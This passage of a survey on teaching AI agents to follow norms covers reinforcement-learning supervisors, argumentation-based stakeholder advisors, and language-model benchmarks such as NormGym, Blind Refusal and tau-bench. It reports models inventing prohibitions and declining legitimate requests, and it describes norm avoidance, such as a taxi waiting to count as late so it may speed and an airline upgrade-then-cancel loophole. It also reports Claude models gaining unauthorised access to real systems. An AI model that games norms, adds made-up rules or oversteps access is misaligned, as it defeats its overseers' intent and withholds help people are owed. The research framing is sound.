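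| ordinary learner | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| learner with violation estimate | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| ordinary learner | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| learner with violation estimate | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but made the agent play badly, because the agent had learned a strategy that relied on eating the ghost. With the violation estimate alone, the agent ate about one ghost every seven games. With both, it won the most games, got the highest average score and committed almost no violations. Pac-Man ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, when he ran into the ghost just as he ate the power pellet.

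A larger maze with two ghosts has too many situations to store a Q value for each in a table, so the learner estimated the values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step. It ate 1.67 ghosts per game without any norms, 0.043 with the supervisor alone, 0.034 with the weighted violation estimate alone, and 0.021 with both. Neufeld suggests that a supervised learner sometimes gets trapped between two scared ghosts and has to eat one, while a learner that expects violations avoids some of these traps.

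Strict priority failed completely in the larger maze. Pac-Man stayed where he started, because by not moving he avoided eating anyone. A care robot with the same design might learn never to enter a resident's room, because that is the safest way to obey N1.

### A learner that can't see the exception

Neufeld also gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost. On the small grid, he went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as without the ban. In the larger maze, where he was allowed to eat only the blue ghost, the learner still avoided both ghosts.

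The theorem prover had handled the permission correctly. But the learner's features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour, so the learner could not tell whether a nearby ghost was blue or orange. When Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the learner ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

The agent thus has two descriptions of the same situation, one for the reasoner and one for the learner, and both must include every fact that a norm depends on. If the care robot's learner has a feature for "another person is present" but none for who that person is, it can't learn N3, however well the rules are written. It will learn to stay silent in front of everybody or to talk in front of everybody, depending on who was in the room during training. Neufeld notes that choosing the right features takes manual work, which may not be feasible in complex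 settings.

The violation estimate is also too crude for some violations. Suppose the robot can remind Anna, alert a carer or recharge. It must remind her now, and if it doesn't, it must alert a carer. Because it can take only one action at a time, the duty to remind her forbids the other two, and the supervisor's strict rules override the duty to alert a carer. Alerting a carer and recharging then get the same penalty, so if the robot doesn't remind Anna, it has no reason to alert a carer rather than recharge.

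A related problem arises when norms conflict. If a higher-ranked norm defeats a lower one, an agent that follows the higher norm incurs no penalty for breaking the lower one. That seems right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but it gives an agent no reason to avoid such conflicts, even when its own earlier choices lead to them.

Later versions address parts of this. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds a technique called violation counting. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) replaces the theorem prover with formulas about sequences of events, and penalises the learner when its history breaks one. Its case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that involve time.

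### Letting the stakeholders argue

The supervisor relies on a single, prewritten set of norms with agreed priorities. In a care home, the family, the manager and the regulator may agree on N1 but disagree about its exceptions. Beishui Liao and colleagues designed an advisor for such cases and named it Jiminy, after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience.

Jiminy gives each stakeholder an avatar, which is a set of rules that produces the arguments the stakeholder would make in a given situation. Jiminy first checks whether these arguments settle which actions the agent may take. If they don't, it pools the stakeholders' norms and checks again. If that also fails, it applies a rule about whose view prevails in that context.

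Benoît Alcaraz combined Jiminy with Neufeld's learner in π-NoCCHIO, the main system in his dissertation, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which he presented in March 2026. Jiminy reasons before every action, which takes computing time and prevents it from learning from what happens next. In π-NoCCHIO, the avatars judge actions only during training, after the agent has taken them.

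After each action, the program extracts facts from the new situation. Counts-as rules turn these facts into arguments about whether a particular norm applies. An argument for an exception attacks the norm, and a reason against the exception attacks that argument in turn. To decide who wins, the program computes the grounded extension:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
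3. Accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when nothing changes.

When Carla and Ben are both in the room, the argument "the nurse on duty is here" attacks N1, and the argument "somebody else is here too" attacks the nurse argument. Nothing attacks the argument about somebody else, so the program accepts it and rejects the nurse argument. N1 then has no attackers left, so it applies. If Ben leaves, the argument about him disappears, the program accepts the nurse argument, and N1 no longer applies. For a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, the calculation took 6 milliseconds on average.

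If two arguments attack each other and nothing else breaks the tie, the grounded extension contains neither. The program then favours the stakeholder with the higher rank. If that doesn't settle the matter, it treats the norm as not applying. This default is wrong for N1, because an unresolved disagreement between the family and the manager would leave the robot free to talk.

If the agent has broken a norm that applies, the learner receives −1. As in Neufeld's version, the learner keeps separate estimates for reward and violations. In one of the dissertation's examples, a self-driving taxi in a city has a customer by the road and an almost empty car park nearby. The taxi must not exceed 50 km/h. Taxis may normally stop on the road, but not if there is parking close by.

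| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

Under strict priority, only the two actions without violations remain, and the taxi drives at 50 km/h. Alcaraz also offers a tolerant version, which keeps every action whose expected number of violations is within a set margin of the lowest expected number. With a margin of 0.3, the agent would accept a 20% chance of one violation in return for a higher reward.

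Once training is over, the operator can remove the avatars to protect the stakeholders' private reasons, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident. The agent then can't follow a new norm without more training, though a person can switch a known norm on or off if the agent has trained for that. Neufeld and colleagues' 2021 supervisor reasons during operation, so it can apply a changed norm immediately. I would prefer the supervisor if the care home decided that agency nurses count as nurses on duty.

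### The badge reader again

Neither strict priority nor a fixed margin gives the right result in the case of Carla's badge. Suppose that in training a simulator reports who is really in the room to the judging program, while the learner gets only the badge reading. The learner finds that answering leads to 0.2 violations of N1 on average and refusing leads to none. Under strict priority it always refuses, even when the question is urgent. With a margin of 0.3, answering counts as acceptable even when the question is trivial.

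Refusing carries no penalty because no norm requires an answer. The home could add an obligation to answer the nurse on duty and give each norm a weight, as π-NoCCHIO allows. If N1 has weight D and the new norm has weight S, the learner compares 0.2 × D with 0.8 × S, which is the cost rule for p = 0.8. To get different results for questions about tablet colours and drug interactions, the home must also weight the two kinds of question differently, and the learner needs a feature that tells them apart.

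### Taxis on a grid

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a simulated taxi in a 10 × 10 grid of roads, pavements and walls. The taxi earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost one point for each slow step and half a point for each fast one. One passenger waited on the road and another at a parking spot, and the taxi lost 5 points for collecting the second. It had three norms: keep off the pavement, don't speed, and don't stop on the road. The last two had exceptions, and some of those had further exceptions.

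After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, the taxi scored 77 points without a violation. The highest possible score without one was 79. The taxi lost the other two points because it represented time too coarsely to tell when "morning" was about to become "day", when taxis go on duty, so it took a step back instead of picking up its passenger.

Three variants tested other features:

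- When a simulated operator randomly reinstated the speed limit, cancelling the exception for late taxis, the taxi learned to comply.
- When a short cut across the pavement became available, the strict version avoided it, and a version with a margin of one violation took it.
- When waiting without a passenger cost nothing, the taxi reached the maximum score of 140.5 with no violations, but it did so in a way nobody had intended.

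These tests show that the parts work together on a small problem. Both agents in the comparison were versions of π-NoCCHIO, so it doesn't test whether the arguments produce better behaviour than Neufeld's simpler rules. The facts the agents used were also always correct.

### Making your own exception

In the third variant, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and a late taxi was allowed to speed. So the taxi waited until evening to pick anybody up, then drove fast the whole way. Judging by the score, this gained it about 4.5 points.

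Alcaraz calls such behaviour norm avoidance. The agent brings about, or waits for, the facts that defeat a norm, and so gets what the norm was supposed to prevent without breaking it. He compares this to reward hacking, where a learner collects reward in a way its designer didn't foresee. A Pac-Man that may eat the blue ghost only when an orange ghost is close could avoid the norm by walking up to the orange ghost first.

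The taxi gets the maximum score with no violations, so an auditor who checks only those two numbers would miss the problem. Alcaraz reports no such behaviour in the main test, where the taxi lost a point for each step it waited. A designer could therefore test an agent thoroughly and see the behaviour only after a small change to the rewards.

The care robot could learn the same trick. Suppose reminders outrank privacy in the last minute before the deadline, and Ben is in Anna's room at 08:00. The robot could ask him to step outside, but that takes effort and he sometimes argues. A robot that learns from reward will tend to wait until 08:14, when N2 defeats N1 and it can speak in front of him.

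One could answer that the designer should have written the exception more carefully, for example by limiting it to cases where the robot has already asked visitors to leave. Alcaraz replies that programmers have overlooked conceptual flaws throughout the history of computing, such as integer overflow and biased data. The taxi example supports his point, because a designer could think an exception for late taxis is harmless and overlook that an agent can learn to be late on purpose.

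A remedy has to separate avoidance from legitimate ways of changing the facts. Asking Ben to leave also changes which norms bind the robot, and it's exactly what the home wants. Alcaraz tested his remedies in small environments that vary three features, and each has a counterpart at 08:14:

| Feature | In the care home |
| --- | --- |
| whether the agent or something else defeated the norm | the robot chose to wait, or Ben arrived only at 08:13 |
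| whether the agent had a fully compliant way to reach its goal | Ben would have left if asked, or he had already refused |
| whether a second goal forced the agent into the state that defeats the norm | the robot had nothing else to do, or it was helping a resident who had fallen |

The simplest rule would keep a norm in force whenever the agent caused the exception. This would penalise the robot that waits, but also the one that stopped to help the fallen resident. Alcaraz says the main difficulty is that a remedy must not block acceptable behaviour. He calls his definition preliminary and says that his remedies, designed only for reinforcement learners, solve part of the problem.

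The second goal is the hardest of the three to check, because a learner's Q values don't record why it did something. A designer could train a second copy of the robot without the last-minute exception and compare the two. If the second copy also arrives at 08:14, the exception wasn't the reason for the delay. If it arrives at 08:00 and asks Ben to leave, the first robot was probably delaying so that the exception would apply. This test requires a separate training run for each exception, and more runs if the agent can combine exceptions.

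## Language models judging which norms apply, from 2023

The methods described so far require somebody to write N1 as a rule, define who counts as a visitor, and choose the features a learner can use, all by hand. A large language model needs much less of this preparation. It is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A designer can describe Anna's room to it in ordinary English and ask whether the robot may mention her tablets.

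*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts by robotics researchers to use language models to judge which norms apply. In 2023, Wu and colleagues had language models write tidying rules from a person's preferences, but some of the rules were too general, such as those that treated all drawers alike. In 2024, He and colleagues gave models short household stories and asked whether anyone had violated a norm. ChatGPT-4 was right between 62.5% and 100% of the time, depending on the kind of norm.

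However, nobody can inspect the steps separately. An engineer whose rule-based robot spoke in front of Ben can open its fact base, find "Anna is alone", and conclude that the rules worked but the camera missed Ben. A language model has no separate list of facts or norms to open. The engineer can ask it for an explanation, but that is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

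Researchers therefore find the faulty step by experiment, often by doing one step for the model. For example, they may tell it the norm. If its score then rises sharply, it had been failing to find the norm, but if the score stays low, the problem is somewhere else.

### The same story in words and pictures

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested perception by presenting the same stories in two formats. The stories covered five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering, with six versions for each norm. A character might follow the norm or break it, and other people might praise, advise or scold him. In the hardest version, a bystander also rebukes people who saw the violation and did nothing.

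GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories and then drew each as a four-panel comic strip. Five models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had violated it.

| Model | Correct from text | Correct from images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| average of all five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

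The norms were the same in both formats, so the 12-point drop suggests that the models had trouble perceiving the facts. Some of the drop may come from unclear drawings, since Chowdhury and colleagues found that praise was hard to recognise in a picture and that a few strips also fitted a different story. But outside evaluators who read the strips for two of the norms gave the same answers as the researchers about 96% of the time, so most of those drawings were clear enough for a person.

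The scores look high partly because six of the eight questions need only a yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time on those. The version with the rebuked bystanders was difficult even as text. To answer correctly, a model has to keep track of who broke the norm, who objected and who stayed silent.

### Which mug?

Suppose a kitchen has one clean mug and two with old coffee in them, and someone asks a robot to pass a mug. The person probably wants the clean one if they are serving drinks and a dirty one if they are washing up. The robot has to use a norm to work out which mug the person means.

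Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 scenes like this and showed them to 210 people. They kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object got or tied for the most votes, and varied the details to make 9,000 test questions. The questions covered seven norms and two norm conflicts, such as whether to clear up a hazard before a dirty plate. The researchers tested twelve models, first giving them a plain description of the scene, then adding a version in formal logic, and finally adding a list of the norms.

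| Model | Description | With formal logic | With logic and norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| average of all twelve | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

Stating the facts more precisely made almost no difference on average, but listing the norms made a large difference. GPT-4.1 applied the norms almost perfectly once they were listed, so its earlier errors came from failing to find them. Llama-3 3B did badly even with the list, so it also had trouble applying norms.

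The jump may overstate the gaps in the models' knowledge. People often disagreed about these scenes. Depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of their answers named the expected object and nothing else. The list specifies which norms the researchers had in mind, so it partly gives away the expected answers. Models also gave inconsistent answers in nearly identical scenes, which ambiguity explains less well.

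These are older models, and the norms are common ones that a model could have learned from its training text. A robot starting work in a particular home also has to learn rules that nobody has written down.

### Learning a norm by watching

Suppose a new care robot sees a manager reprimand a carer for discussing a resident's tablets in the lounge while a visitor sits nearby. At least three norms would explain this:

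- A: don't discuss medication when anyone else is present.
- B: don't discuss medication in the lounge.
- C: don't discuss medication in front of visitors.

Later a carer discusses tablets in a bedroom while a nurse listens, and the manager, who is present, doesn't object. That counts against A. Then a carer and a resident discuss tablets alone in the lounge, again without objection, which counts against B and leaves only C. The robot learned from the reprimand that there was a norm, but it needed the two unpunished conversations to work out which one.

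*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can reason this way. A model controls a newcomer in a grid-shaped café with scripted characters who pursue their own goals. Everyone is subject to a hidden norm, and a character who violates it gets a red cross that everyone can see. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from training. One requires everybody to leave by the left door, another allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and others prescribe the shape of a queue or reserve seats for a particular group.

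The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the norm is. It then carries its final belief into new episodes, where the shortest route to its goal always violates the norm. A run succeeds only if the newcomer completes its task without violating the norm.

The table gives results for the café. Models with open weights are those whose trained parameters anyone can download.

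| Model | Weights | Goals completed | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | open | 49.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | open | 38.3% | 1.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | open | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | open | 3.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | closed | 99.7% | 90.7% |

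The last row separates inferring a norm from acting on it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of runs when it had to infer the norm and 90.7% when the researchers stated it. Failure to infer the norm therefore accounts for about 47 points of its shortfall, and failure to act on a known norm for about 9. Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of runs in unfamiliar layouts, so what it had learned wasn't specific to the café.

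The four open-weight models are all small, so their scores are better evidence about small models than about open-weight models in general. They also completed few of their goals, so much of their trouble was unrelated to norms. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner separately on each norm for a million steps. It succeeded in at most 12.7% of runs in the café.

People reached 88%, based on the best performance on each of 25 norms. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but the average person may well have done worse.

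### Learning only from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' beliefs improved mainly in the first 50 steps and little after that, although the models kept violating the norm and getting crosses. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other characters' violations, and barely at all when the models watched characters comply. In the care-home example, this would be like noticing the reprimand but ignoring the two conversations that ruled out A and B.

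In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that characters must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other characters made 173 such moves and got no cross. The model dropped this belief only when it got a cross for a move of its own. Under AGM's rules for revision, one of those 173 moves should have been enough to make the model drop the belief, if it trusted that every violation gets a cross.

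A care robot that learned this way would have to disclose something to learn each privacy norm. People who did the task said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and learning from their own violations.

The models also made up norms. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the statements in each final belief, and it labeled 43% of Claude Opus 5's statements as extra rules not in the real norm. In one case, Opus 5 had worked out how the queue bent but added off-limits areas and a required exit route. A robot that invents prohibitions could seem well behaved while failing to do much of its job.

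Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 33 of the norms helped only a little. Its success rate on the other 17 rose from 0% to 13.7% with the best method, which trained it both to choose permitted moves and to judge other characters' moves. The model still hardly changed its beliefs after watching other characters.

NormGym's norms can be harder to guess than a care home's. A norm against discussing tablets in front of visitors has an obvious reason, which helps a newcomer guess it, but a norm about even-numbered turns has none. NormGym is easier in that every violation gets an immediate public mark, while a real manager might complain a week later and in private.

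### Norms and habits

The people a newcomer watches also have habits that nobody enforces. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models can tell such habits from norms. In the experiment, a newcomer answers exam questions and can improve its answers by debating with two other agents. These agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a star symbol or replacing "therefore" with the invented word "plok". Otherwise they reply "No response."

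A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates rarely learned the norm, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. The researchers then added a second component that studied the debates and rewrote the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. They tried four designs of this component, each with several models. With Gemma 4 31B, the messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 34.5% for GPT-5 nano.

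Some of the remaining failures look like problems with carrying out a norm. For example, a model can correctly judge that it must use "true" exactly twice and still miscount. The components followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, 60.8% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17.2% of the time.

The researchers next gave the other agents habits that had no effect on access to the debate. The components copied these habits too, and those that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The component identified this norm but added that messages must also contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

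Making the habits more burdensome didn't help. The newcomer had a limit of 200 words, and the habits now included opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying is burdensome.

They conclude that the models imitate without working out what the community enforces. For two of the four designs, the instructions may explain the copying. One tells the model to make the message consistent with the patterns in past conversations, and those patterns include the habits. The second infers the norm only from agents who already follow it, so it has no refusals to compare with their behavior. The remaining two designs do use refusals and still copied, though less, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

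NormGym includes a similar test with a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues gave all the background characters an unpunished habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had already solved perfectly. It still solved six perfectly and never mistook the habit for the norm, although in one of the other two it treated the characters' pauses as evidence of a queueing rule. However, the model found these norms easy, and a red cross marks the offending move, whereas a refusal to talk doesn't show which part of the message caused it.

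### No vehicles in the park

Even an agent that knows the exact words of a norm may apply it wrongly. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases, which can't be decided from the word alone.

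The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. Townspeople might want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the ban on vehicles was presumably meant to keep the park quiet and safe, and a truck on a pedestal doesn't threaten either.

The letter of a rule is what its words cover, and its purpose is what the rule is meant to achieve. N1's letter covers anyone else who is present, while its purpose is to keep medical information from people who aren't entitled to it. A case can fall under either the letter or the purpose without falling under the other.

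| Who else could hear | Letter of the norms | Purpose of N1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna's baby granddaughter, left with her for a minute | forbids speaking | gives no reason for silence |
| Carla, on duty after a shift swap that nobody recorded | forbids speaking | gives no reason for silence |
| Ben, on speakerphone from his car | allows speaking | calls for silence |

Rule-based programs apply norms exactly as written, so a designer has to anticipate each such case. Norm avoidance, as when the taxi waited so that it would become late, also exploits a gap between a norm's wording and its purpose. A language model could in principle infer the purpose of N1 and take into account that Ben can hear.

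### When a rule has lost its force

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models notice when a rule no longer deserves compliance. They used 1,290 invented requests for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were sound. The others came from a body with no authority to impose them, were unjust or absurd, were applied unfairly, or allowed a justified exception. The absurd rules included some that no longer served their purpose, and the exceptions included emergencies, like an ambulance driving into Hart's park.

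The researchers collected answers from 18 model configurations in seven families. On average, the models gave usable help with 24.6% of requests to evade the defective or overridden rules and 4.2% of requests to evade sound ones. They distinguished somewhat between the two but usually declined both. Many of the requests called for potentially dangerous knowledge, such as how to get past a security system. When requests to evade defective or overridden rules didn't call for such knowledge, the models still declined 59.6% of them.

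Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests about defective or overridden rules, the highest rate of any model, but it also helped people evade sound rules 33.5% of the time. The GPT-5.4 models helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests about defective or overridden rules. Both rates matter because a model can raise its score on these requests by helping everybody.

GPT-5.4 also judged whether each answer discussed what was wrong with the rule. It found that 56.5% of the refusals did, which suggests that those models recognised the problem but didn't act on it. In the other 43.5%, the models may have missed the exception altogether. The 56.5% figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too often credited answers with discussing the problem. When it judged that an answer didn't discuss the problem, the reviewers agreed 96% of the time.

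Declining isn't always a mistake. The model has only the user's account, and a user who wants to get round a sound rule can invent an injustice. Pattison and colleagues reduced this problem by using stories in which the injustice was obvious, but a deployed model can't tell a true story from a well-written false one. The study also counts an answer as a refusal if it sympathises and points the user to a legal complaint, since the user still can't do what they asked, but that may be the best advice for some tenants with an unfair landlord.

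The robot has the same problem when a man at Anna's door claims to be an agency nurse whose badge is broken. N3's purpose would cover him if he is telling the truth. A robot that insists on a badge may frustrate a real nurse, but it will also stop an impostor.

### Judgement or written rules

The best argument for learned judgement is that nobody can list every situation in advance. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that people have to encode norms by hand for systems based on formal logic, and that researchers have used such systems mainly in simplified environments. A model trained on text about babies, speakerphones and shift swaps can take them into account without a new rule for each.

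Written rules are more consistent than language models' judgments and easier to check. The calculus of Olson and colleagues always gives the same answer for the same instructions and facts, and a person can trace which instruction prevailed. Abrams and colleagues found that language models can change their answers when a scene changes only slightly. They ran most of their models with randomness turned off, so turning it off isn't enough to make a model consistent.

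A designer can combine the two by stating the norms in plain language and letting the model apply them. This prevents most failures to find a norm, as the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol show. But GPT-5.6 Sol still broke a norm or didn't finish the job in 9.3% of runs where it had been given the norm. If that rate carried over to a care home, a robot that gave 40 reminders a day would fail about four times a day.

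The other combination is to have the language model fill in the fact base and use written rules to determine which norms apply. An engineer can then inspect the facts and the norms separately again. But if the model has to record whether anyone else is present, it will correctly enter "no" while Ben listens on speakerphone, and the robot will speak. The designer could instead have the model record whether anyone who isn't entitled to the information can hear. The model would then have to judge who is entitled, and the engineer could check its answer but not how it reached that answer.

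## Language-model agents under written policies, from 2024

Businesses now use language models as agents that follow written policies. The model gets the policy in plain English and has to apply it to each customer. It also gets tools, which are functions it can call to look up or change records. Such an agent is easier to study than a care robot because most of its facts are in a database. A researcher can compare the records before and after a conversation to see what the agent changed.

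### A customer, a database and a policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the test that a lot of later work builds on. It has two settings, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. The agent can read the policy and the conversation, but can reach the database only through its tools.

Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that only one final state of the database is correct under the policy. A run passes if the database ends in that state and the agent has told the customer everything the customer needed to know.

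A business needs an agent that handles the same case correctly every time, so the test also measures pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k successes divided by the number of ways to pick any k attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 21%.

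GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested, passed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its chance of passing the same shop task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

Yao and colleagues removed the policy to test how much the models used it. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had depended mostly on common sense. Its score on the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5's airline score fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so it had hardly been using the policy there.

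### One cancellation, from facts to permitted action

The airline's rule on cancellations is a general ban with exceptions, like N1 and N3. The agent may cancel a reservation only if at least one of these is true:

- the customer booked it within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- the reservation is in business class;
- the customer bought travel insurance and is cancelling for health or weather reasons.

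If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent can't cancel and must pass the case to a person. Before any change, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The cancellation tool doesn't check any of the conditions for cancelling.

Suppose a customer called Omar writes at 15:00 on 15 May that he is ill and wants to cancel. The agent goes through the same loop as the care robot:

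1. It asks for his user ID, his reservation number and his reason, then looks up the reservation.
2. It adds the facts it finds. Omar booked an economy ticket at 10:00 on 12 May, bought insurance, and flies on 20 May.
3. It derives that he booked 77 hours ago, that he hasn't flown any part of the trip, and that illness counts as a health reason.
4. The ban on cancelling, the insurance exception and the duty to get a yes are all triggered.
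5. The insurance exception defeats the ban.
6. The agent may cancel once Omar has agreed to the details.

One different fact can change the answer. If Omar had booked at 16:00 on 14 May, he could cancel for any reason. If he is well but has changed his plans, the agent must refuse. The agent has no tool for checking whether he is ill, so whether the exception applies depends on what he says.

The policy also permits norm avoidance. Suppose Omar has no insurance and has simply changed his plans. Any customer may pay to move to a higher cabin, and business reservations can always be cancelled, so the agent could upgrade Omar to business class and then cancel, which would presumably refund the upgrade too. Each step complies with the policy's wording, but together they get around the limit on cancelling economy tickets.

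The scoring also misses some policy violations. If the agent cancels without waiting for Omar's yes, it violates the policy, but the run passes because the database ends in the correct state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this. Several newer tests, including those in *Beyond IVR* (2026) and *CXBench* (2026), therefore score the procedure as well as the result.

### Harder tests and higher scores

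In June 2025 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released a successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025). It adds a telecom setting where the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps. In March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, which adds spoken conversations and τ-Knowledge, a banking test.

In τ-Knowledge, the agent has to search company documents instead of getting a short policy at the start. There are 698 documents, and an average task requires 18.6 of them, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026). GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% in May.

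Scores on the older settings are much higher. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first on the telecom tasks, at 99.3%. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* ranked Claude Fable 5 first on the airline tasks in October 2026, at 80.2%.

A single model shows the same spread. In October 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha reported that its model Kolibri-1 scored 94.7% for telecom, 76.7% for the airline, 69.9% for the shop and 38.1% for banking, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*. The low banking score suggests that models still have trouble finding the relevant norms, much as GPT-4.1 did with the mugs. But banking tasks are also longer, averaging 9.5 tool calls, while *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives an average of 3.2 for τ²-bench.

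Scores from different years can be compared only roughly, because some tasks are faulty and test settings affect results. A Princeton University page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, so faulty tasks may have caused some of GPT-4o's failures in 2024. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) found that deleting a model's earlier reasoning between turns, as the official code does, lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

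### Dropping a fact and what rested on it

Suppose the agent has noted that Omar is insured and has concluded that he may cancel. If it then notices that the insurance belongs to a different reservation, it has to drop both statements and keep the booking date. Doyle's truth maintenance system could identify which statements to drop from its stored reasons, but a language model has to work this out again from the conversation.

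In 2024, researchers began testing whether language models revise their conclusions correctly when information changes. Belief-R tested whether models withdraw a conclusion that new information undermines and keep their other conclusions. LongMemEval included questions about facts that a user had since updated. One later test, DeltaLogic (2026), changes one premise in a logic problem and checks whether the model changes exactly the answers that depended on it.

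*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had to name the birthplace of a museum's founder. The agent read that Mara Lin founded the museum and that she was born in Bellhaven. The researchers then deleted the sentence about Bellhaven. An agent trained with an older method still answered "Bellhaven", citing the sentence about the museum. One trained with the paper's method replied that the evidence didn't give her birthplace.

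Even the better agent responded correctly only 69.36% of the time when the researchers changed the meaning of the evidence, compared with 92.21% when they only reworded it. An airline agent with the same weakness would sometimes cancel a ticket because of insurance, even after receiving information that the insurance didn't exist.

Some current models do well on a different requirement, that the same evidence should lead to the same belief however it is arranged. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this by changing the order of the evidence and presenting pieces separately or together. On one of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.26 decibans and Claude Opus 5 by 0.55. A deciban is a unit for the strength of evidence, and 0.55 decibans would raise a 50% probability to only about 53%. But these tests did not include withdrawn evidence,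 so a model could do well on them and still make the Bellhaven mistake.

An agent also shouldn't change a belief without a reason. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes revision caused by evidence from drift, which happens without new information. If Omar says for the third time that he bought insurance, and the record still shows none, his repeating it gives the agent no new evidence.

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models in misconfigured tests had gained unauthorised access to real systems, mostly because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation. This mistake made attacking the systems seem permitted, but one model continued even after recognising that its target was real.

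### Turning the policy into a gate

A model that knows the policy may still not follow it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent based on gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model, on τ²-bench. By their count, 66.3% of the agent's changes to the airline's records violated the policy. They therefore built a gate, a program that checks each tool call before it runs.

A language model translates the policy into rules once, in advance, and ordinary code then enforces them. Each rule lists the tools it covers, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. There are two types:

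- A **prohibition** blocks the tool while its condition is true. For example, the agent can't change the flights while the ticket is basic economy.
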